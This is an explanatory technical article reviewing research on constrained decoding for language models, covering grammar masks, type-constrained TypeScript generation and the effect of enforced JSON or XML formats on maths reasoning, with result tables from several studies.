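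Real grammars have far more than two beginnings. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct outputs and the mask produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and the mask 363, because there the mask happened to favour the most likely answer, while ASAp was still far from the right probabilities. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems, and on some of them ASAp's probabilities hardly improved over 2,000 outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that progress can be slow because ASAp has to run into each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the output.

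Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, move the learning earlier. Their system, SHIM, collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and records which are valid. A small model then learns to estimate c(v) from the candidate token and the constrainer's current position in the grammar. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

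They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical expressions. On 12 of them, the simpler of SHIM's two full versions came closer than the mask to the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for the mask and 16.62 for ASAp. SHIM was probably faster than the mask because it avoided beginnings that force a long ending. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

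A developer has to retrain SHIM for each grammar and each model, though this takes only minutes once the free outputs exist. The evidence for database queries is also thin. It covers only four, and on one of them the plain mask stayed closest to the model's preferences. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness and speed but not whether the outputs were correct.

### Rewriting an output or keeping several drafts

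The software can also finish a masked output first and improve it afterwards. In the method from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the software cuts the output at some point, generates a new ending under the mask, and then decides which version to keep. The simplest variant rewrites the whole output and compares the two versions by dividing the free model's probability for each by the mask's. In the toy case, this ratio is 0.009 / 0.90 = 0.01 for A and 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9 for B. The software always accepts a change from A to B, because the ratio rises, but accepts a change from B to A only about 1% of the time (0.01 / 0.9).

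The probabilities approach the correct values gradually, because generating with the mask produces B only one time in ten. In the toy case, ten such rewrites raise B's share from 10% to about 66%, still short of the correct 91%, and each output then requires eleven rounds of generation.

The method suits tasks that need many varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the database program SQLite. The scripts were starting inputs for a fuzzer, which searches for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. Generating scripts without constraints and discarding the invalid ones was impractical, because only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs obeyed the grammar. Starting from 100 scripts generated with the mask, an hour of fuzzing reached 28.26% of the branches in SQLite's code. ASAp's scripts reached 29.91%, and those from the best rewriting variant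 reached 33.70%.

However, that variant was not the closest to the model's own probabilities. Among the three rewriting variants, the closer ones had slightly lower coverage, so removing the distortion can't fully explain the gain. The study also covers only one model and two programs.

Another repair writes many drafts in parallel. After each token, the software weights every draft by the share of the model's probability that was on tokens the mask allows, then copies or drops drafts in proportion to their weights. In the toy case, about 90 of 100 drafts start with A and 10 with B. At the second step, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and each B draft a weight of 0.9. The totals are 0.9 for A and 9 for B, so about 91% of the surviving drafts start with B.

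This works well only with enough drafts. With five, there is a 59% chance that none starts with B. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using a small approximate copy of the language model to estimate which tokens are likely to end well. Their software also checks that a valid ending still fits within the token limit. As far as they know, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service don't make this check. The method works only for rules that a finite-state machine can represent.

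### Models that fill in several positions at once

All these repairs assume that the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, drawing each token independently. Checking each position separately doesn't even guarantee a valid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a dot is acceptable in either position, but two independent draws can produce "..".

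Their method represents the rule as a finite-state machine and draws the tokens for all positions together from the combinations the machine permits. This guarantees a valid output, but the software must still choose which tokens to keep and which to turn back into blanks for the next step. Diffusion models normally keep the tokens with the highest confidence. Dang and Ermon compared choosing by the model's original confidence with choosing by a confidence recalculated under the rule. The table shows the share of exactly correct function calls in Python format on two sets of tasks, xLAM and BFCL-Live.

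| Model and tasks | No constraint | Rule enforced, original confidence | Rule enforced, recalculated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, xLAM | 56.1% | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| Dream-7B, BFCL-Live | 22.4% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, xLAM | 60.1% | 58.7% | 71.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, BFCL-Live | 50.3% | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Filtering out invalid combinations usually improved results a lot, but it didn't achieve the full gain, and for LLaDA on xLAM it did slightly worse than no constraint. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it multiplies probabilities along a single left-to-right path. The choice of confidence mattered much less when the same calls had to be in JSON, which the models already handled better, and on xLAM the original confidence did marginally better.

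The first version of the repair processed the positions one after another and more than doubled the running time. A later version, which splits the text into halves and processes them in parallel, added only 4%.

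## TypeScript generated under enforced type rules

In the PyTorch example, a mask distorted the choice among allowed outputs. Constrainers for whole programming languages have a further problem, which is that they often forbid correct programs. The best-studied case is TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A type is a category of values, such as numbers or strings, and it determines what a program may do with a value. Before the program runs, TypeScript's compiler checks these rules. Suppose that `text` is a string:

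```
const num = Number(text);
return parseInt(num, 10);
```

The first line turns the string into a number. The second passes that number to parseInt, which accepts only strings, so the compiler reports a type error. A mask based on TypeScript's grammar would allow both lines because their syntax is valid.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript written by six open models came from failed type checks, which also catch undeclared names, and the other 6% came from syntax. The pattern is similar in other languages. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026) reports that missing imports and incompatible parameter types cause most compilation errors in every language it covers, followed by undeclared variables.

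### Checking types in unfinished code

The ordinary compiler can't serve as a constrainer because it checks only finished programs. Nagy and colleagues give the example of `1 + myString`. Where the program needs a number, this expression looks wrong, but the model could still continue it as `1 + myString.length`, which is a number. The constrainer therefore has to determine which types an unfinished expression could still have when completed.

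The constrainer built by Mündler and colleagues reads the code character by character and tracks its position in the grammar, as a JSON constrainer does. It also records the type of every declared variable and the type the current function must return. After `parseInt(num`, it has recorded that `num` is a number and that `parseInt` needs a string. It then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose links are operations. The operation `.toString` leads from "number" to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string", so the constrainer allows `.toString()`.

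It blocks three continuations that a grammar would accept:

- `, 10)` would end the argument while it is still a number.
- `()` would call a number as if it were a function.
- `ber` would turn `num` into `number`, a variable that the program never declared.

Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote the first of these. With it, the model chose `.toString()`.

Type rules can also force a model to add missing code. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that used a loop to search for a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the loop found none. The constrainer prevented the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1`.

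Checking the whole vocabulary at every step made every task take more than five minutes. The software instead draws one token, checks it, and draws again if it fails, which gives the same probabilities as a mask. For Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. On average, the constraint increased the median time per task by 39% on one set of problems and 52% on another.

### The gains reported in 2025

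Those two sets were TypeScript versions of MBPP and HumanEval, another collection of short programming exercises. When the six models wrote functions from a description, the type constraint reduced compilation failures by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Perfect syntax enforcement would have removed at most 9% and 5% of the failures, respectively.

The number of problems solved rose by only 3.5% on average. Qwen2.5 32B improved from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. Only 17 of its 636 HumanEval programs had failed to compile without the constraint, so even making all 17 correct would have raised its score by only 2.7 percentage points.

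The constraint helped more with repairs, where a model received a program that didn't compile along with the compiler's error message. It increased the number of correct programs by an average of 37%. Gemma 2 2B's share of correct repairs on HumanEval rose from 11.6% to 20.9%.

### The same constrainer applied to every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same constrainer with the same six models and came to the opposite conclusion. They ran each model ten times on HumanEval at each of three temperatures, and repeated this on MBPP with the weakest and strongest models. The models solved more problems without the constraints in all 24 combinations of model, problem set and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The table shows the HumanEval results at a temperature of 0.1.

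| Model | Solved, no constraint | Solved, types enforced | Compiled, no constraint | Compiled, types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

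The constraint raised the compile rate mainly for weaker models, especially at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, CodeLlama's rate rose from 85.5% to 92.0% and Gemma 2 2B's from 83.3% to 87.6%. For the three strongest models, the constraint lowered the rate at every temperature. The rate improved in only 9 of the 24 combinations Biagiola and colleagues tested, although they write that the constraint generally improves it.

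Some constrained programs failed to compile because generation stopped before they were complete. At a temperature of 0.1, 3.5% of Qwen's constrained HumanEval answers hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, while almost none of its unconstrained answers did. The constrainer also crashed on some programs.

Unfinished programs explain only part of the loss. Qwen's compile rate fell by 7.2 points, but its share of solved problems fell by 10.0 points, so the constraint also increased the share of programs that compiled but were wrong. Gemma 2 9B's programs compiled equally often with and without the constraint, but its share of solved problems was 7.9 points lower with it.

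### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used HumanEval at temperature 1 with the same time and token limits, so their results can be compared. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | No constraint, 2025 | No constraint, 2026 | Types enforced, 2025 | Types enforced, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 26.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 40.8% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
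| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 74.7% |

The studies' unconstrained results differ by at most 2.6 points, so most of the disagreement is in the constrained results, probably because the studies used the constrainer differently.

Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without a constraint, kept every program that compiled, and used the constrainer only to replace those that didn't. They did this to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript, which theirs does not. Replacing these programs could raise the score but not lower it. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program from the start, so it could also break programs that would otherwise have been correct.

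The 2025 results therefore apply to using the constrainer as a fallback, and the 2026 results to leaving it on all the time. Even as a fallback, its benefit is uncertain, because the 2025 study reports no unconstrained second attempt for comparison. In that study, 103 of Gemma 2 2B's 636 HumanEval programs failed to compile, and a constrained second attempt reduced this to 44. If every attempt had the same 16% risk of failure, an unconstrained second attempt would have left about 17. The real number would probably have been higher, because failures usually concentrate on hard problems.

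### Sound and complete constrainers

A constrainer is sound if it rejects every invalid program and complete if it allows every valid one. Mündler and colleagues designed their constrainer to be sound, but it is not complete. It doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. It also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript, and its search skips very complicated types so that the search always ends.

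These gaps affect many ordinary programs. Without a constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled. When Biagiola and colleagues ran the constrainer's check on them, it rejected 982, or 23%.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a mask can't make an allowed answer less probable. If that result applies here, the lower scores must come from correct programs that the constrainer forbids, or from crashes and time limits. Time limits alone probably don't explain them, because the constrained models typically took only 5 to 12 seconds per problem in the 2025 study.

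### A helper function defined too late

One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained solution loops through the numbers and calls `isPalindrome` on each. It defines that function below the loop, so the call is a forward reference, which TypeScript allows.

The constrainer accepts only names that the program has already declared or that TypeScript provides. When the model has written `is`, the constrainer blocks the rest of `isPalindrome`. The model instead completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then tries to put the palindrome test in a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The program compiles but gives the wrong answer. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` leads the model to repeat the same text until it runs out of time or tokens.

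Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability that the models assigned to the programs. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones for 22% of problems, and significantly more probable for 2%. For Gemma 2 2B, the least probable outputs were those that hit a limit. On problems that the model solved both with and without the constraint, the probabilities were nearly the same.

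A model can also get stuck after the constrainer correctly rejects something. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, CodeLlama started to sort a number as if it were a list. The constrainer blocked `.sort`, and the model wrote a chain of text operations that never ended. Nagy and colleagues describe a program that declares a variable as constant and later changes it. When the constrainer blocks the change, the model can no longer alter the declaration, and it typically adds useless code. These failures don't explain the lower scores, because the original programs wouldn't have compiled either.

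When type constraints correctly reject a model's code, the model may still replace it with something wrong. In a Java example from *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model had to return the first odd number in a list but returned an undefined variable. Type constraints led it to another wrong answer that had the right type. *TyFlow* proposes training models on the steps of type checking so that they learn the rules.

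### Training the model to fit the constrainer

When a constrainer can't accept everything a model writes, a developer can train the model to write programs that it does accept. Biagiola and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B. They selected problems for which the constrainer had accepted fewer than a tenth of the model's programs. These made up about a quarter of each collection. During training, the model received a reward of 1 for each program that passed the constrainer's check and 0 otherwise.

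Gemma then reached the time limit 53% to 73% less often and the token limit 74% to 94% less often. The table shows how many problems the two models solved at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model and problems | Types enforced, before | Types enforced, after | No constraint, before | No constraint, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
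| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

Training clearly helped Qwen under the constraint. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap closed mainly because the model got worse without the constraint. The reward didn't depend on whether a program solved the problem, so a program like the one with the unused `isN` would have received the full reward. In all four rows, the original model without the constraint still did better than the trained model with it. The test problems included those used for training, so the benefit might be smaller on new problems.

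### One forbidden space

The other remedy is to make the constrainer complete. This is impractical for TypeScript, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration format in which a line such as `port = 8080` sets a value. They wrote a complete grammar for it, then removed individual features. The models generated 100 documents from descriptions, and the table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference.

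| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| No optional spaces at all | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |

The complete grammar improved Gemma's result by 54% and Qwen2.5's by 2.5%. The 80-billion-parameter model gained nothing because it made almost no syntax errors. Qwen2.5 gained little partly because most of its errors weren't syntactic. Without a constraint, it produced 102 invalid documents, 66 of which defined the same key twice, which the grammar permits.

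Forbidding the space before the equals sign reduced the largest model's result from 62.5% to 1.9%. The model hit a time or token limit on nearly every document, even though TOML never requires that space. Banning comments did no harm, probably because the models didn't need them for these documents. The damage therefore depends more on how often the model uses the excluded syntax than on how much of the language the constrainer excludes.

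*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes a system that collects a model's failed outputs and has another model write small filters that recognize the typical mistakes. A filter may reject valid programs as long as the model rarely writes them. For instance, one TypeScript filter rejects any answer that starts with a space, because Qwen2.5 1.5B almost always left such answers empty. The filters raised this model's compile rate on TypeScript by more than 60%, bringing its performance close to that of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B without filters.

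### Grammar and types in a small part of TypeScript

The type check in ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, is complete for the part of TypeScript it covers but not sound, so the model can begin some programs that it can't finish correctly. The 2025 constrainer is instead sound but not complete. Nagy and colleagues note that no type check on unfinished programs can be both for this task.

They chose 72 MBPP problems that can be solved in this part of the language and gave them to three small code models at five temperatures. The table shows how many of each model's 360 programs compiled. The last row is for the constrainer from Mündler and colleagues.

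| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| ChopChop, grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop, types enforced | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| The 2025 type constrainer | 337 | 351 | 347 |

Enforcing the grammar alone gave worse results than no constraint for all three models. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to their grammar, which covers only a small part of TypeScript and so excludes many programs that would have compiled. For example, the grammar doesn't allow `new Array`, so models sometimes wrote `newArray`, which it accepts as a function name. That function doesn't exist, so the program failed to compile. The type rules blocked such invented names.

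The 2025 constrainer did best overall, probably because it covers more of the language. The difference was largest at a temperature of 1, where 67 of DeepSeek-Coder's 72 programs compiled with it, 28 with ChopChop's type rules and 9 without a constraint. Nagy and colleagues measured only whether programs compiled, so their results don't contradict the finding that type constraints can reduce the number of problems solved. TreeCoder's type check helped CodeLlama-7B solve more problems, but that result is for Python.

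### Showing the model the compiler's error

Several of the researchers who built the 2025 constrainer have since tried showing the model its errors instead of masking tokens. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) checks programs in Rust, a language with especially strict rules, while the model is still writing them. The software fills the gaps in the unfinished program with placeholders, much as TreeCoder's Rust search does, and runs the ordinary compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the software stops the model, shows it the error message and lets it try again.

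The check is designed to be complete, so it ignores errors that later code could resolve, including calls to functions the model hasn't defined yet. It also works with commercial models that don't expose the token probabilities needed for masking.

The researchers tested seven models on two demanding tasks, translating C libraries into Rust and using recently changed library functions. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs failed to compile. Ordinary compiler feedback on finished programs reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. Even with Claude Opus 4.8, 51.8% of translations failed to compile without feedback, compared with 7.5% with feedback on finished programs and 2.6% with both kinds. The model's share of correct translations rose from 32.0% without feedback to 61.0% with feedback on finished programs and 62.3% with both, so ordinary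 compiler feedback provided nearly all of the gain. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues could not compare their method with constrained decoding because they knew of no constrainer for Rust.

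## Maths problems answered inside a required format

Researchers and developers have argued since 2024 about whether required formats make models reason worse. The TypeScript constrainer lowered scores because it forbade correct programs. A JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer rules out almost no correct answers to maths problems, so enforcing it should be harmless.

The worry is plausible because a model without a separate reasoning stage works out a problem in the text of its reply, and each step becomes input for the next. A format that shortens these steps, or puts the answer before them, can change the result.

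### The 2024 finding and its prompts

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute. In one example, Eliza works 45 hours, earning 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times that rate for the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered 460 dollars in ordinary prose but gave a wrong answer when it had to follow a format.

They tested five models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with nine prompt wordings per format. "JSON mode" in the table is a provider setting that is meant to produce valid JSON but doesn't enforce particular fields.

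| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | – |

Some of these losses have little to do with reasoning, because about 60% of Claude's JSON replies and 23% of Llama's had parsing errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost none, so its drop is better evidence that the format hurts reasoning. But when the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing any fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% and Claude 87.0%, close to their free-text results.

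Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats. The main objection was that the prompts were unequal. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Both the free-text prompt and the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included an instruction to think step by step. The free-text prompt also had an instruction to write "The final answer is" followed by the answer. The only format instruction in the JSON-mode prompt was "You must use the tool", and the prompt didn't name a tool, list any fields or mention JSON.

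Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the fields and included a worked example. With matched prompts, Llama 3 8B solved 77% of the GSM8K problems without enforcement and 78% with it. On the letter task, the figures were 73% and 77%, a difference of about six questions out of 150. The prompt mattered more than enforcement, because enforced free text scored 68% on that task, nine points below enforced JSON.

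The company stands to gain from this result, but one of Tam and colleagues' own tests partly supports it. GPT-4o-mini solved 87.2% of the GSM8K problems when prompted for JSON, 91.7% when OpenAI's service enforced a schema, and 94.6% when it answered in free text.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Models can therefore do better with enforced JSON than with requested JSON and still do worse than with free text. Lee and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered first in free text, then with prompts that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and finally with the same prompts and the format enforced. A correct answer counted even if its format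 was invalid.

Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. The request lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also ran significance tests on all 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39, and the harm came from enforcement alone in only 3 of these.

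They conclude that the prompt causes most of the damage. But in 12 of the other 36 cases, both the request and the enforcement had a significant effect, and the losses in maths were larger than the averages. The table shows the change in maths accuracy compared with free text, in percentage points.

| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced | XML requested | XML enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.5 | −10.9 |
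| Qwen3-8B | −9.1 | −15.6 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −4.7 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −13.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −11.9 | −22.8 | −6.0 | −13.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 | −14.2 | −2.7 |

Enforcing JSON lowered the scores of four of the six models by another 3.5 to 10.9 points, and enforcing XML lowered the scores of five by another 4.4 to 7.9. Lee and colleagues don't explain this, but the grammars may be part of the reason. Their XML grammar forbids the signs "<" and ">" in the reasoning, which maths needs for inequalities. JSON allows only certain characters after a backslash, so a model can't write `\sqrt`, LaTeX for a square root, unless it doubles the backslash. Without enforcement, a model can break these rules and still get credit for the right answer. If this is the cause, the loss resembles the one in TypeScript, where the constrainer also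 blocked things that the models normally write.

The models also tended to write less when they had to use a format. Of the formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the same model's free-text reply, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text were least likely to become wrong when the length hardly changed. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40% of right answers became wrong. This pattern was nearly the same with and without enforcement. It is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that requesting a format shortens the models' working.

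### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the trouble comes from solving the problem and formatting the answer at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered in free text from a prompt that didn't mention the format, then rewrote its answer in the required format in a second call. In the other, they turned on the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before starting the visible reply.

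Rewriting the answer in the required format in a second call significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In maths, the six models lost 5 to 10 points when they reasoned and formatted together, but with a second call they scored between 1 point below free text and 3 points above it. Thinking also removed most of the loss in maths, leaving a loss of at most 3 points compared with free text after thinking. It was less reliable overall, significantly worsening 11 combinations.

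On the science questions, five of the six models scored higher after the rewrite than in free text, by up to 8 points. Changing the format alone can't correct a wrong answer, so either the second call gave the models a chance to correct themselves, or the scoring program had missed some of the free-text answers. The second call also roughly doubles the number of tokens, which matters to developers who pay per token.

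### The same prompt with and without enforcement

Nguyen and colleagues judged enforcement more favourably in October 2026. They used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. In each comparison, they kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only the enforcement. The table shows some of their GSM8K results, both when the model reasons inside a JSON field and when it reasons in ordinary prose and then gives only the answer in JSON.

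| Model | All in JSON, requested | All in JSON, enforced | Prose then JSON, requested | Prose then JSON, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7% | 77.1% | 78.8% | 82.8% |

Enforcement matched or beat the unconstrained version in every such comparison on GSM8K and the letter task, which is consistent with their proof about allowed answers. The largest gains came from making replies readable by software rather than from better reasoning. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% because software could read almost none of its JSON replies without enforcement.

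Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict between Nguyen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as wrong, so enforcement could raise scores a lot by making replies readable. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format could not raise scores, and any harm to the reasoning still showed in the results. The stricter scoring is more relevant to a developer whose program rejects unreadable replies.

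Both studies favour reasoning in prose before giving the formatted answer. With enforcement on, all nine models that Nguyen and colleagues tested on GSM8K did at least as well when they reasoned in prose before a JSON answer as when they reasoned inside the JSON. The gap was largest for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 75.8% with prose reasoning and 63.4% with reasoning inside the JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues also forced the models' reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 75.8% to 77.7% but made almost no difference to the larger models. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. The AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so the phrase may have had no real effect on either model. The study has no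 unconstrained results for AIME, so it doesn't show whether enforcement is as harmless on hard maths as on school problems.

### Limiting the answer to its possible range

Nguyen and colleagues also tested schemas that allowed only possible answers: non-negative integers for GSM8K, integers from 0 to 999 for AIME, and exactly four letters for the letter task.

The letter task produced the largest gain. When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose first, enforcing the JSON format left its score at 53.6%, but requiring a four-letter answer raised it by 17.4 points to 71.0%. The constraint restored dropped letters, for example turning "oya" into "oyaa", and removed extra letters and stray spaces. Cleaning up the reply afterwards would fix the spaces just as well, but couldn't reliably add or delete the right letter.

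In maths, the constraint helped mostly by changing how answers were written. For example, it turned 28.00 into 28, which the scoring program could match exactly. Stronger models also gained less. Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 94.7% to 95.7% on the four-name task.

The developer has to know the range of possible answers in advance, because the rule for GSM8K would exclude correct answers such as −3 or 2.5 on other problems. The prompt should also match the rule. When Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only other words, such as "Good" or "Bad", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

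### Which field comes first

A model writes the fields of a JSON object in order. If "answer" comes before "reason", the model writes its answer before any working, so the reason it then gives can't change the answer.

This happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Tam and colleagues' letter task. In JSON mode, it put the answer first in every reply, and its accuracy was 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. JSON mode allows fields in any order, but an enforced schema can set the order, as the invoice grammar did. A developer whose schema lists the answer first may therefore cause the same mistake in every reply.

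Leaving out the reasoning field has a similar effect. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked GPT-4o to solve hard maths problems and reply with only an answer field. It solved 17.0% of them, compared with 58.7% when the format also had a field for reasoning.

Putting the reasoning field first helps only if the model uses it to work out the answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B scored only 2.0% on the letter task, although the enforced schema put the reason before the answer. Kurt got 77% from Llama 3 8B on the same kind of task, also with enforced JSON and the reasoning first. Kurt's prompt included a worked example that named the last letter of each word, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt had no example.

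### Enforcing only the final answer

Software can also leave the reasoning unconstrained and enforce the format only where the answer begins. *CRANE* (2025) does this with markers such as "<<" and ">>". The software starts enforcing a grammar when the model writes the opening marker and stops when the model writes the closing one. A reply can contain several such stretches, so the software can also enforce the grammar on expressions in the middle of the reasoning.

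*CRANE* also gives a theoretical argument for letting a model write out its reasoning. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the proof, a model that must choose its output from a finite set, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. Writing intermediate steps lets the model do more computation before it answers.

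The model has to write the markers at the right time. A model that never wrote "<<" would never trigger the grammar, and one that used it to mean "much less than" would trigger it too early. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed a related method in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token. The "prose then JSON" results above come from this method, using the token that normally ends the model's reply as the trigger. Instead of ending the reply there, the software switched the mask on and had the model write the answer in JSON.

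For Eliza's wages, the model would write its working in prose and arrive at 400 + 60 = 460. The mask would then prevent it from stopping until it had written an object with an "answer" field, whose value could contain only digits. The model would probably write 460, because its working would already be in the context.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, switching to a constraint added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, far fewer than a second call to a model would add. It also avoids the problem with inequality signs and backslashes, because the reasoning is outside the XML or JSON.

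### Long forms and models near their limit

Fan argued in June 2026 that the harm depends on a model's spare capacity, because keeping track of fields, brackets and quotation marks competes with the maths, and that this matters only when the problem is already hard for the model. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems in a collection of competition maths. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Another was a long JSON form that asked for a restatement of the problem, known values with their units, a strategy, possible pitfalls and a check of every step. A third asked for nearly the same things in prose.

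| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss came from the length limit. Its JSON replies reached the 2,048-token limit 49% of the time, and its score rose to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly improved the score, so the limit doesn't explain that model's loss.

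A short JSON form with only "reasoning" and "answer" fields lowered scores little or not at all, so JSON itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In the same set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with the form and 59.0% in free text, while Haiku did slightly better with the form. Lee and colleagues also found no drop in maths scores when Haiku 4.5 used a simple JSON format.

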